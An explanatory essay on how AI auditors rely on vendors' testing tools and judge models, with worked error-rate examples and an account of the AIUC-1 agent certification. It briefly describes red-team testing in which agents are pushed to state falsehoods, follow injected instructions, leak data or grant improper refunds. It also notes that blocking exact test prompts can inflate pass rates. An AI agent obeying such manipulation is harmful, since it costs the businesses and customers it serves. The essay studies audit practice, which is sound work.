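# Auditors' reliance on commercial testing tools, and how those tools should be verified

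## What does an auditor certify, and where do testing tools come in?

An AI auditor examines an AI system, or the company that runs it, and signs a conclusion for people who cannot examine it themselves. Auditors do much of this work with software, often written by another company.

In an invented example, a company sells an AI agent that handles refund requests for online shops. Before buying it, a retailer wants to know whether customers can talk the agent into refunds they have no right to. The company shows the retailer a certificate signed by an auditor. The auditor relied on a vendor's software to test the agent rather than trying to trick it personally. The software sent the agent 1,000 prepared conversations, scored the replies and reported a pass, with failures in 2 per cent of conversations against a limit of 3 per cent. The auditor read the result and the company's policies, interviewed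 two engineers and signed, but only the vendor knows how the software arrived at the 2 per cent figure. The retailer's position is an ordinary one, as real schemes now offer certificates for AI agents (AIUC-1 is a standard for them).

### Four documents a buyer might see

People use "certified" and "audited" loosely, and the documents behind the words differ in how much their signers commit to.

In the strict sense, an audit opinion is about a company's financial statements. *AS 3101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of company auditors, prescribes what the opinion must contain. An accounting firm gives its view that the statements are fair "in all material respects". The firm must have planned its work to get reasonable assurance, meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the statements contain no material misstatement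 through error or fraud. It examines evidence "on a test basis", meaning by sampling. Management remains responsible for the statements, while the firm signs the opinion and is responsible for it. Firms also report to the regulator which other accounting firms took part in the audit. None of the required elements of the opinion concerns the software the firm used.

Attestation is the wider term. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standards bodies' vocabulary for this field, defines it as issuing a statement, after a decision, that an object meets specified requirements. US accountants use the word for engagements on matters other than historical financial statements, and Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) describes three levels of service. In an examination, the accountant obtains reasonable assurance and gives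 an opinion. A review involves less work and yields a conclusion with limited assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out listed procedures and reports the findings without giving an opinion. The SOC 2 report, an attestation on a service company's controls over security and related matters, is an examination.

These levels matter when an accountant uses a testing tool. Suppose an accountant runs the vendor's software on the refund agent and writes down the score. This is complete and honest work as an agreed-upon procedure, because the client has to acknowledge that the procedure suits its purpose and the accountant vouches only for having carried it out. GAO's *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*, part of the US government's auditing rules, cautions anyone ordering such work that the auditor will not have done enough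 to make recommendations. In an examination, the same score has to support the accountant's own opinion, so the accountant must also judge whether the score is good evidence.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a certificate is the product of a third-party attestation. The certification body that issues it must be independent of whoever provides the certified object and must have no interest in the object as a user. Work by an outside firm still counts as first-party if the firm acts on the provider's behalf and under its control, so a tool vendor that tests an agent at its maker's direction is doing first-party work. A certification body can issue a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, without testing any particular agent, because the certificate concerns how a company organises its handling of AI.

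The laboratory test report makes the narrowest claim. It records what a laboratory found when it determined some characteristic of an item by a set procedure. Accreditors apply this limit strictly. In European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting*, a laboratory that had printed the tested product's unique serial number in its report still could not omit the usual statement that the results relate only to the items tested. Even the customer's written agreement would not have allowed the omission, because a reader might otherwise take the results for approval of a whole lot or for product certification.

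A test of an AI agent covers one version, with one set of instructions and connected systems, on one date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, warns that a conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" as a system changes. It calls for findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them fail.

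### From test result to buyer

Together, the documents describe a process in which the vendor selects conversations and runs the test. The auditor reviews the result, decides whether the agent meets the requirement, and writes a report. A certification body, which may be the auditor's own employer, then issues the certificate, and the buyer reads it. The record shrinks from 1,000 transcripts to a percentage, then to a paragraph in the audit report, and finally to a line on the certificate, so a buyer who sees only that line cannot tell what the transcripts contained.

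ISO/IEC define the review before a decision as considering the results and whether the selection and testing were suitable, adequate and effective. So on paper, the auditor should ask whether these 1,000 conversations were the right ones and whether the software scored them properly. An auditor who could not have designed the test may have trouble answering these questions.

### Why auditors buy tools, and what the tools do

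The most obvious reason to automate testing is scale. One person would need about 83 hours to read 1,000 conversations at five minutes each, and would have to start again when the developer changes the agent. Automation also makes audits more consistent, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it wherever feasible.

A shortage of skills also gives auditors a reason to use ready-made tools, but it leaves them badly placed to judge those tools. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that firms offering AI assurance struggle to hire people who combine machine learning with law, governance and knowledge of standards, and that they mostly train auditors in-house. In June 2026 the industry association techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), still found no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. For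 *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and catalogued 390 audit tools. A government auditor told them that putting together open-source tools takes "expertise to know what to look for", which is much the same problem.

How much judgment passes from the auditor to the vendor depends on what the tool does.

Some tools collect evidence by saving logs, taking screenshots or reading a system's settings. For example, auditors use Selenium, a free program that operates a web browser automatically, to imitate users and record what a platform shows those users. The vendor's choices affect what gets recorded, and auditors may miss a gap in the log, but they can read the log themselves.

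Other tools analyse evidence that someone has already gathered. They group transcripts, count refusals or, like the popular program SHAP, estimate which inputs drove a model's output. The auditor then relies on a method that someone else chose, and such methods can mislead. Ojewale and colleagues, for example, cite work arguing that the values SHAP computes are easy to misuse. The auditor still has to draw a conclusion from the analysis, and can go back to the underlying material if something looks odd.

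A tool that delivers a verdict (pass, fail, 87 out of 100) leaves the auditor much less to do. The vendor has already decided which situations to test, what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many. An auditor who copies the verdict into a report adopts all of those decisions, perhaps without knowing what they were. A single product may collect data, analyse it and judge the results, so an auditor can rely on it lightly for logs and heavily for scores in the same engagement.

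Many of these products are proprietary, and their vendors may withhold several kinds of information. If the vendor withholds the test cases, the auditor cannot tell whether the tricks in them resemble those that the retailer's customers will try. If the scoring rules are undisclosed, the auditor cannot tell whether an agent fails when it promises an improper refund but never pays it. The 3 per cent threshold may be based on a study of fraud losses or on very little evidence. The vendor may know how often the tool errs and not publish the figure, or may never have measured it. And if the vendor revises the tests without notice, this year's 2 per cent and last year's come from different tests.

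There is a reasonable case for keeping test cases secret, since a developer who has them can tune an agent to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against such gaming. But that risk gives hardly any reason to withhold error rates or a record of version changes.

In Ojewale and colleagues' catalogue, 22.1 per cent of all tools were proprietary. The share was 30.1 per cent among tools for analysing a system's performance and 42.4 per cent among tools for explaining a model's behaviour. They collected only publicly listed tools and stopped in September 2023, so the figures probably understate auditors' use of closed software. Even when a tool's code is public, its proper use can be disputed, as SHAP's still is.

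### What it would mean for a tool to be right

Validity is the degree to which a tool measures what people take its result to show. The retailer takes the 2 per cent to show how the agent will treat dishonest customers. If most of the vendor's conversations feature a stranger who claims to be a system administrator, the test may measure resistance to one crude trick and leave out patient, plausible liars. An auditor in government told Ojewale and colleagues of a similar worry, that a tester can alter a system's inputs freely and produce combinations that no real user presents.

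Reliability differs from validity. A tool is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when someone repeats the test on the same system. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid. Repeating a test can therefore show that a tool is unreliable, but agreement between runs doesn't prove that the tool is valid.

Validating a tool or method means producing evidence that it is fit for a stated use. ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017) gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory has to validate for human serum before using it on serum. By the same reasoning, evidence that a tool scores English shopping conversations accurately does not show that it can do the same for an agent that discusses medication in Spanish.

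Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable behaviour that it correctly passes. Suppose the refund agent really fails in 50 of the 1,000 conversations, or 5 per cent. A tool with 40 per cent sensitivity and 100 per cent specificity flags 20 of those failures and raises no false alarms. It reports a failure rate of 2 per cent, so the agent passes. A second tool, with 80 per cent sensitivity and 96 per cent specificity, flags 40 of the 50 failures and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 acceptable conversations. It reports a failure rate of 7.8 per cent, so the same agent fails.

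In general, if *p* is the true failure rate, the rate a tool can be expected to report is

reported rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

An auditor who knew both properties of the tool could solve this for *p* to estimate the true rate, provided the tool errs on this agent about as often as it did when someone measured it. Without knowing those properties, the auditor can't tell whether the reported 2 per cent reflects a true rate of 2, 5 or 10 per cent.

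### Who vouches for whom

Accreditation is the established way to address doubts about a certifier. An authoritative body formally recognises that an auditor, certification body or laboratory is competent for stated tasks. JASANZ's *What’s the difference between accreditation and certification?* gives the example of a dairy farm that needs a certificate for its milk. To find a certification body it can trust, the farm looks for one accredited by JASANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand. JASANZ does not certify anything itself. Accreditation bodies examine one another by peer evaluation, and since 1 January 2026 one organisation, the Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), has run the worldwide arrangement for recognising each other's work. Accountants answer to different institutions. In the United States, the AICPA, a professional body, writes the attestation standards,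 and the PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies.

AI auditing has begun to get such backing. The British and Dutch accreditation bodies have accredited the certification body BSI to certify AI management systems, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit firms that test AI applications, and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* invites companies that offer a testing service, "not just testing product". In August CREST launched an accreditation for cybersecurity firms that test AI. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), it is meant to help buyers judge whether a provider has the necessary expertise.

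All of these schemes assess organisations. An accreditation body can vouch for an auditor's competence, which ought to include choosing good instruments, and laboratory accreditation covers equipment and methods to some extent. But the tool has no separate status in the system. BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* lists the kinds of body that the worldwide arrangement covers. They include laboratories, certification bodies, inspection bodies and even producers of the reference materials that laboratories use to check their measurements, but not makers of testing software.

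The UK government considered an option that would have come closer. Besides registering individual professionals and accrediting firms, it looked at certifying assurance processes, so that a provider could earn a quality mark for, say, its performance testing procedure. It chose to build up the profession first because it judged the market too immature for certification. Best practice was still forming, and a certificate might imply a consensus that did not exist. Certification would also make it harder for firms to update their methods. Experience in cybersecurity, where approval under one scheme took six months to a year on average, suggested that small firms would struggle with the delay and cost.

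Brundage and colleagues would have auditors define their own metrics and criteria. This keeps the judgment with the person who signs, but it requires skills that are in short supply. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require academic peer review of audit tools, or vetting by a regulator. Either would require vendors to show outsiders the test cases and scoring rules they now keep private.

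## Whose decisions are inside a tool's verdict?

A vendor makes at least five decisions before an auditor sees a result. It chooses the harm to measure, the test cases that represent that harm, the way to score the outputs, the threshold for passing, and the rule that combines several scores into one. The auditor's ability to revisit these decisions depends mostly on what the vendor provides with the verdict.

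### From a harm to a number

The refund agent could harm a retailer by paying refunds to people who have no right to them, revealing one customer's address to another, or turning honest customers away. A tool that counts only improper refunds gives a perfect score to an agent that refuses everybody. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, a commentary on AI regulation, describes a model that was "competently predicting the wrong thing", and warns that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen a system's objective may only certify that choice. An auditor who starts after a vendor has chosen the tool's objective runs the same risk.

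Research on audit methods often leaves aside the choice of what to test for. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) examines how much access to an AI system an auditor needs, and treats that choice as already made. Sometimes a law makes it. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring tools for disparate impact, meaning that a tool disadvantages some groups more than others. In the refund agent's case, the testing tool's vendor chose what to test for. Even a secretive vendor has to say what its tool measures, so the auditor can usually inspect the choice but has little power to change it. The auditor can add a test from another source of how the agent treats honest customers, or state in the report that the conclusion covers only improper refunds.

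The choice of test cases is harder to see. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs but not see how it works inside. An auditor who runs a vendor's tool has less access than this, because the vendor chooses the inputs. Suppose the agent fails on 1 per cent of crude tricks and 10 per cent of patient, plausible lies. If the vendor writes 900 crude tricks and 100 plausible lies, the agent fails 19 times in 1,000 and passes under a 3 per cent limit. With 500 of each, it fails 55 times and exceeds the limit.

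A vendor that keeps its prompts secret to prevent gaming can still tell the auditor how many prompts of each kind it used and how the agent did on each kind. The auditor could then reweight the result to match the people who write to the retailer. Without that breakdown, the auditor has to write and send extra prompts.

Next, someone or something has to label each reply as acceptable or a failure. A tool may do this with a judge model, a language model that scores another system's outputs by following instructions the vendor wrote. Those instructions determine how the judge labels borderline cases, such as when the agent promises a refund but never pays it. Cen and Alur say one advantage of black-box evidence is that an auditor can attribute it definitively to the system under audit. This is true of the agent's replies but not of the labels, which come from the judge. If the vendor releases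 the labeled transcripts, the auditor can rescore a sample by hand.

Setting the pass line includes a choice about who bears the burden of proof, though it looks like the simplest of the five decisions. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and rejects it only if the data would be surprising were it true. They compare this to a legal presumption, which the other side has to overturn. The pass line then determines how often the audit will wrongly fail a system or wrongly pass one.

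Suppose the refund agent is tested on 1,000 prompts with perfect scoring, and the auditor tolerates a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a presumption about its true failure rate. If the auditor presumes that the rate is no higher than 3 per cent, it takes about 40 failures to overturn the presumption. If the auditor presumes that the rate is 3 per cent or more, overturning the presumption takes about 20 failures or fewer. An agent with 25 failures is therefore acceptable under the first presumption but unproven under the second. A vendor that compares the count with 30 has adopted neither presumption, and an agent whose true failure rate is exactly 3 per cent has roughly an even chance of passing. The auditor can apply a different threshold only if the tool reports the numbers of failures and prompts, rather than just "pass".

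Finally, the vendor decides how to combine scores. An agent might score 95 for resisting fraud, 60 for protecting customers' data and 97 for courtesy. It passes if its average, which is 84, must reach 80, but fails if every score must. Similarly, if a tool sends each prompt three times, an agent that gives in once passes that prompt under a majority rule but fails it if one failure is enough. An auditor with the separate scores can combine them differently in a few minutes.

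### A good agent fails and a worse one passes

Scoring errors can change one agent's verdict, and they can also put two agents in the wrong order. Suppose refund agents from two companies are tested with two tools that use different judge models. Each agent receives 1,000 adversarial prompts (messages written to provoke a failure) and fails the audit if the judge flags more than 3 per cent of its replies.

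| | Agent A, scored by Judge A | Agent B, scored by Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2% | 4% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Judge's specificity | 98% | 99.9% |
| Real failures | 20 | 40 |
| Real failures flagged | 16 | 24 |
| Acceptable replies wrongly flagged | about 20 of 980 | about 1 of 960 |
| Flagged rate | about 3.6% | about 2.5% |
| Verdict | fail | pass |

Agent B fails twice as often as Agent A, yet it gets the certificate. Judge A catches most failures, but more than half of its flags are false alarms, which push a decent agent over the failure limit for certification. Judge B misses 16 of the 40 failures.

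A quick check would probably favour the wrong judge. If the auditor of Agent B reads all 25 flagged replies, about 24 will be genuine failures, so Judge B will look excellent. Its vendor could also truthfully advertise higher accuracy, because Judge B labels 98.3 per cent of replies correctly and Judge A only 97.6 per cent. When failures are rare, a judge can miss many of them and still label nearly all replies correctly.

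Solving the earlier formula for the true failure rate corrects the distortion:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the flags that false alarms alone would produce. The denominator is the judge's chance of flagging a real failure minus its chance of flagging an acceptable reply. If that difference is zero, the flags carry no information and the formula has no answer. For Agent A, using the unrounded flagged rate, the result is (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0156 / 0.78, or 2 per cent. For Agent B, it is (0.02496 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.02396 / 0.599, or 4 per cent.

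The correction depends heavily on the error rates used. A flagged rate of 2.5 per cent implies a true rate of 4 per cent if Judge B produced it, but only about 0.6 per cent if Judge A did.

Correcting the rate also widens the uncertainty. With 1,000 prompts, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 per cent for Agent A and from about 2.4 to 5.6 per cent for Agent B, even if the auditor knows the error rates exactly. Both intervals include the 3 per cent limit. An auditor would need somewhat more than 2,000 prompts to place Agent A below the limit with 95 per cent confidence.

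To measure the judge's error rates, people carefully label a set of replies and compare their labels with the judge's. Researchers have done this for some judge models, but for a proprietary tool the vendor may be the only one with the necessary judge, prompts and past replies. If the vendor releases the transcripts, the auditor can make a rough estimate. False alarms are easy to find because they are all among the flagged replies, but missed failures are scattered among the unflagged ones. For Agent B, 16 of the 975 unflagged replies are missed failures. An auditor who reads 100 of the 975 at random, a day's work at five minutes each, has about a one-in-six chance of finding none of them.

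### Believing on someone else's reasons

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. Someone who has never read a medical study can rationally accept that smoking causes lung cancer. But the layperson's reasons are about the expert, and hearing of the expert does not strengthen the case for the claim itself. Hardwig therefore argues that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

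In the refund case, the retailer trusts the auditor and the auditor trusts the vendor. Their trust rests on evidence only if the vendor has measured its judge's error rates on replies like these. Otherwise none of the three has that evidence, even though the retailer and perhaps the auditor have behaved reasonably. Bringing in another expert to recommend the vendor doesn't help unless that expert has checked the judge's error rates. A layperson who checks experts by asking other experts has, in Hardwig's words, "only extended and refined this reliance".

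Hardwig also argues that a rational layperson has to let an expert dismiss their objections, because only someone with the relevant training can tell whether the objections are good. If that is right, an auditor who can't assess a tool has no rational basis for insisting that its verdict is wrong, and a contractual right to override the tool is of little use to that auditor.

There is an exception for evidence that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to pressure. Hardwig thinks such evidence matters more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, because peers can test the argument themselves. By that reasoning, auditors who cannot examine a tool have the most reason to ask who pays its vendor.

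In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thinks Hardwig makes lay trust sound too blind, and lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. An auditor comparing two tools could use any of them. On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors.

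Track records may be a novice's best evidence, because many claims become easier to check with time. Today only an astronomer can say whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. A tool's verdict also becomes easier to check once a retailer starts using a certified agent and can count the losses. But the record will be one-sided. If agents that fail the test are never used, nobody learns which of them failed unfairly, and a retailer may never discover successful lies by the agents that passed.

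Goldman also asks when a second opinion adds anything to the first, which matters a great deal for an auditor who signs after a tool has passed an agent. The signature is extra evidence only if

P(auditor signs | tool passes the agent, agent is acceptable) > P(auditor signs | tool passes the agent, agent is not acceptable).

Once the tool has passed an agent, the auditor must be more likely to sign if the agent is acceptable than if it isn't. If the two probabilities are equal, the auditor is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector" of the tool. This describes an auditor who signs every pass, since both probabilities are 1. It also describes one who refuses one pass in five for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as missing paperwork.

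Suppose that half of all agents are acceptable, and that the tool passes 90 per cent of the acceptable ones and 30 per cent of the others. A pass then raises the chance that an agent is acceptable from 50 to 75 per cent. If an auditor signs every pass, the chance stays at 75 per cent after the signature. An auditor who reads transcripts might sign 95 per cent of the passes given to acceptable agents and only half of those given to the others, in which case the signature would raise the chance to about 85 per cent.

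Coady rejects the general principle behind this argument in *When experts disagree*, arguing that it rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples offered for it are unconvincing. Auditing suggests one plausible exception to the principle. Suppose an auditor tries five tools, finds four of them poor, and then signs off on every agent the fifth one passes. The auditor adds nothing to the tool's verdict on any particular agent. But a buyer who knew only that some tool had passed the agent learns something from the signature, because the auditor was selective about tools. An auditor who uses whichever tool the client already pays for doesn't provide even that information.

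Novices have good reason to judge the experts who testify about an issue rather than the issue itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper in the same debate, calls it extremely unpromising for a novice to settle an expert question directly, since the experts' training gives them a significant edge. The retailer is in that position, but an auditor sells the ability to examine the question itself, at least in part. An auditor who can only judge vendors by reputation offers little more than the retailer could do alone.

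Buyers may want such certificates anyway, and Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) suggests why. From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to fields such as medicine, teaching and the environment, which Power attributes to political demands for accountability. The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, points to the worry that checking can satisfy such demands without finding out very much. Tool scores suit this kind of checking because it is easy to document that someone ran the test and that 2 per cent is below 3 per cent, but much harder to document that the 2 per cent has anything to do with dishonest customers.

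It is uncertain how far to take this. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) revisits three criticisms of the book: that it concentrated on the United Kingdom, that it tended to pick cases where the effect was already present, and that it had no theory of what keeps the effect going. The second criticism matters most here, because it means that the book gives a reason to look for ritual in AI certification but can't be used to estimate how common that ritual is.

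### Relying on instruments one cannot build

There is a strong case that none of this should trouble auditors much. Doctors act on results from blood analysers they could not repair, and engineers trust calculations by software they could not write. Nobody thinks the analyser's maker is treating the patient. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was produced, and neither the experimentalists nor the theoreticians in the field could have designed, built and maintained the equipment. Yet one participant was confident that the measurement was good. Hardwig argues that people who insisted on intellectual independence in everything would only end up with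 cruder and less tested beliefs.

The same argument applies to audits. A vendor that tests hundreds of agents sees more tricks than an auditor who examines ten, so a test the auditor wrote would probably be worse than the vendor's. A fixed tool also protects buyers, because an auditor paid by the developer could otherwise set aside results the developer dislikes. On this view, a certificate is more trustworthy when the auditor gives up some discretion to a good tool, and the auditor keeps authority by knowing which tool to use and how to interpret its results in each case.

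This seems right about building tools, and nobody should require auditors to build them. But the comparison with doctors assumes that auditors can question a tool's result as doctors can question a test's. If doctors use a test with Judge A's error rates for a disease that 2 per cent of patients have, fewer than half of the positive results will be correct. A doctor who knows this will order a different test before starting a risky treatment. But if the test reports only "positive", the manufacturer publishes no error rates, no other test exists, and the hospital forbids doctors to act against the result, then the manufacturer has made the diagnosis, even though the doctor signs the prescription.

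The physicists also differ from an auditor with a closed tool in that they met before publishing to argue over the methods of analysis, so people with the relevant skills could challenge one another's work. Hardwig suggests that in such a case it may be the group that knows the result, with each member entitled to say "we know" and perhaps none to say "I know". An auditor and a vendor could form such a group, but only if the vendor will discuss its scoring with the auditor.

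An auditor can rely on a tool and still make the judgment if four conditions are met. These conditions come from what the doctor loses in the bad hospital.

The auditor needs to know the tool's error rates for the use at hand. Without them, the auditor of Agent B sees a figure of 2.5 per cent and a pass, and has no reason to doubt the result.

Published error rates are still claims by the company selling the tool, so the auditor also needs a way to compare tools. The simplest is to run a second judge on the same replies. On Agent B's 1,000 replies, Judge A would flag about 51, while Judge B flagged 25. A gap that wide means something is wrong with at least one judge, and the auditor should read the replies on which they disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because two products may use the same underlying model as their judge and so make the same mistakes.

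Comparing tools is of little use to auditors who have to use a particular one, or who must issue a certificate whenever it reports a pass. Auditors therefore need to be free to choose a tool and to override its verdict. Pressure from clients is a serious worry, but making the tool's verdict binding would also make its errors binding. A scheme could instead require auditors to record each override, with their reasons and the transcripts they relied on, so that someone else can check whether the overrides always favour the client.

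Lastly, the auditor must be competent to interpret the result. An auditor who isn't would be guessing when they override the tool, and Hardwig's argument for deferring to the vendor would apply. Interpreting a result takes a narrower set of skills than building a tool. The auditor has to notice that the prompts don't resemble what the retailer's customers write, know that a flagged rate is not a failure rate, and recognise an improper refund in a transcript. Even auditors with these skills may be hard to find, since firms told the UK government that they have trouble hiring.

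If all four conditions were in place, the auditor of Agent A would correct the flagged rate to 2 per cent, read the 36 flagged replies and find about 20 of them acceptable. Because the interval would still reach 3.5 per cent, the auditor would order more prompts before deciding. The auditor of Agent B would work out a true rate of about 4 per cent and withhold the certificate, although the tool reported a pass.

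An auditor who meets all four conditions has made the judgment their own, but it may still be mistaken. A careful vendor's tool could well be right more often than a mediocre auditor who meets them. An auditor who meets none of the conditions can still do honest work by signing a narrower report, which names the tool, its version and its score but gives no opinion on whether the agent is safe to buy. Accountants limit their agreed-upon procedures reports in the same way.

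## In AI certification today, who runs the tests and who signs?

In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. AIUC wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, signs and issues the certificates, and sells insurance for AI agents. Accounting and security firms act as auditors. They review a developer's policies, settings and records, then write and sign a report, but they do not run the tests.

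The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser. The controls cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

### From scoping to certificate

Schellman, an American accounting and security firm, was the first AIUC-1 auditor. Its *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba, another auditing firm, describes a slightly different division of labour in *AIUC-1 Certification Services*. The steps below combine the two accounts.

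| Step | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The developer, with the auditor | A list of the agents to certify |
| Gap assessment | AIUC or the auditor | A list of missing policies and safeguards |
| Remediation | The developer, with AIUC's help | New policies and technical fixes |
| Technical testing | AIUC | Results of attacks on the agent |
| Final audit | The auditor | A report on whether the agent conforms |
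| Certification | AIUC | A certificate |
| Retests | AIUC | New test results every quarter |

Developers have a lot of freedom in choosing what to have certified. Schellman suggests starting with the agents that act most independently, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most harm. But AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out, so the developer decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data flows to include. The maker of the refund agent could submit a version that chats on a website and can refund up to $50, then sell the retailer a version that answers email and can refund $500. The certificate would be genuine but of little use to the retailer.

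AIUC called for wider scopes than that in its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, as the response is titled, proposes a definition of an AI agent and recommends assessing the whole configured system, including its prompts, tools, permissions and points of human approval.

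In Schellman's account, AIUC's team then collects the developer's policies, technical documents and test procedures, looks for gaps and helps to fill them, including with operational practices and technical changes. Afterwards AIUC tests the agent it has helped to improve. In Sensiba's account, the auditor reviews the evidence before the tests, and the developer fixes any weaknesses found in testing before it gets a certificate.

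Buyers benefit when developers fix faults, but the fixes make the final score harder to interpret. Suppose the refund agent fails 60 of 1,000 prompts, and its developer blocks the exact wording of 40 of them. If AIUC sent the same prompts again, the agent would fail 20, or 2 per cent, and pass under a 3 per cent limit. A dishonest customer who reworded the trick would still succeed about as often as before. New prompts would expose this, so a buyer needs to know whether the final test used any.

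AIUC tests an agent by attacking it. It tries to make the agent state falsehoods, obey instructions hidden in material it reads (prompt injection), leak data, misuse its tools or produce harmful content. Announcing its appointment in February, Schellman (2026) described thousands of scenarios based on real-world incidents. According to *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki at ai-era.pages.dev, the automation software maker UiPath reported more than 2,000 scenarios for its own certificate.

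In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC uses an unauthorised refund to illustrate how the evidence fits together. The developer shows the settings that restrict which tools the agent can use, the transaction limits, and a log of the agent's actions. The developer may also show that a human approves sensitive actions. Then a tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope.

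An auditor can check most of the developer's evidence without relying on anyone's scoring. Sensiba says that AIUC-1 requires auditors to review production code, configuration and logs, so an auditor can check directly whether the code contains a $50 refund limit. A hard limit holds however persuasive a customer is, but it doesn't prevent the agent from granting improper refunds within the limit. To assess whether the agent does so, the auditor depends on AIUC's attacks and its labels for the agent's replies.

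BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls the auditor's part the "Operational Controls Audit", which fits its narrow scope. BSI assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls against the scheme's requirements. Schellman's and Sensiba's descriptions of AIUC's tests omit the scoring rules, pass mark and error rates. Auditors also can't choose another tester, because AIUC runs the tests whichever firm performs the audit. Auditors would regain some independence if AIUC gave them the test transcripts.

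Some controls are not tested adversarially. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society areas, and advises buyers to ask what testing was done for those requirements.

A certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a maker of customer-service agents. Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results. Quarterly testing is frequent for a certification, but a developer that replaces its model the day after a test could run the new one untested for almost three months. AIUC recommends reassessing whatever is affected when the model, prompts, tools or permissions change.

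The standard also changes every quarter, as Sensiba notes, to keep up with new research and incidents. That helps the tests stay relevant but makes one quarter's results harder to compare with another's. AIUC suggested to the Financial Stability Board that assurance records identify the version of the assessment criteria and the date and scope of testing, which would help here too.

### AIUC approves its own auditors

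The auditors' announcements could easily give the impression that an outside body accredited them for AIUC-1. Schellman called itself the "first accredited auditor" in its headline but "authorized" in the text. In the same announcement, its chief executive mentioned that Schellman was the first ISO/IEC 42001 certification body accredited by ANAB, the American accreditation body, but that accreditation covers audits of AI management systems, not AIUC-1.

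Zeltser says that AIUC accredits the auditors, and the other announcements are consistent with this. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, described its provisional accreditation as being for AIUC's own certification programme. BSI lists three outside accreditors, from the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but only for ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba doesn't name its accreditor, but says that full accreditation will follow a witness audit "completed to AIUC-1 standards". In a witness audit, an assessor watches the firm carry out a real audit.

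ANAB uses much the same method. To accredit Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001, it watched the firm audit organisations during a process that ran from February to about the end of September, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*. AIUC may watch its auditors just as closely, but unlike AIUC, ANAB doesn't own the standard or sell the tests, and other accreditation bodies review its work.

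Scheme owners commonly approve the firms that assess against their standards. The payment card industry does this for its security standard, and Schellman holds that approval too. AIUC-1 differs in that an auditor's most useful criticism would often concern AIUC's own tests. For example, an auditor who reported that AIUC's judge model missed half the improper refunds would be criticising the company that decides whether it stays an AIUC-1 auditor. AIUC might welcome the criticism, but the auditor has a reason to hesitate that it wouldn't have if ANAB decided.

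By the time Sensiba joined, the auditors also included BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. The developer chooses among them, and Zeltser notes that auditors compete for repeat business. A strict auditor can therefore lose clients as well as AIUC's goodwill.

### The accountants' institute joins

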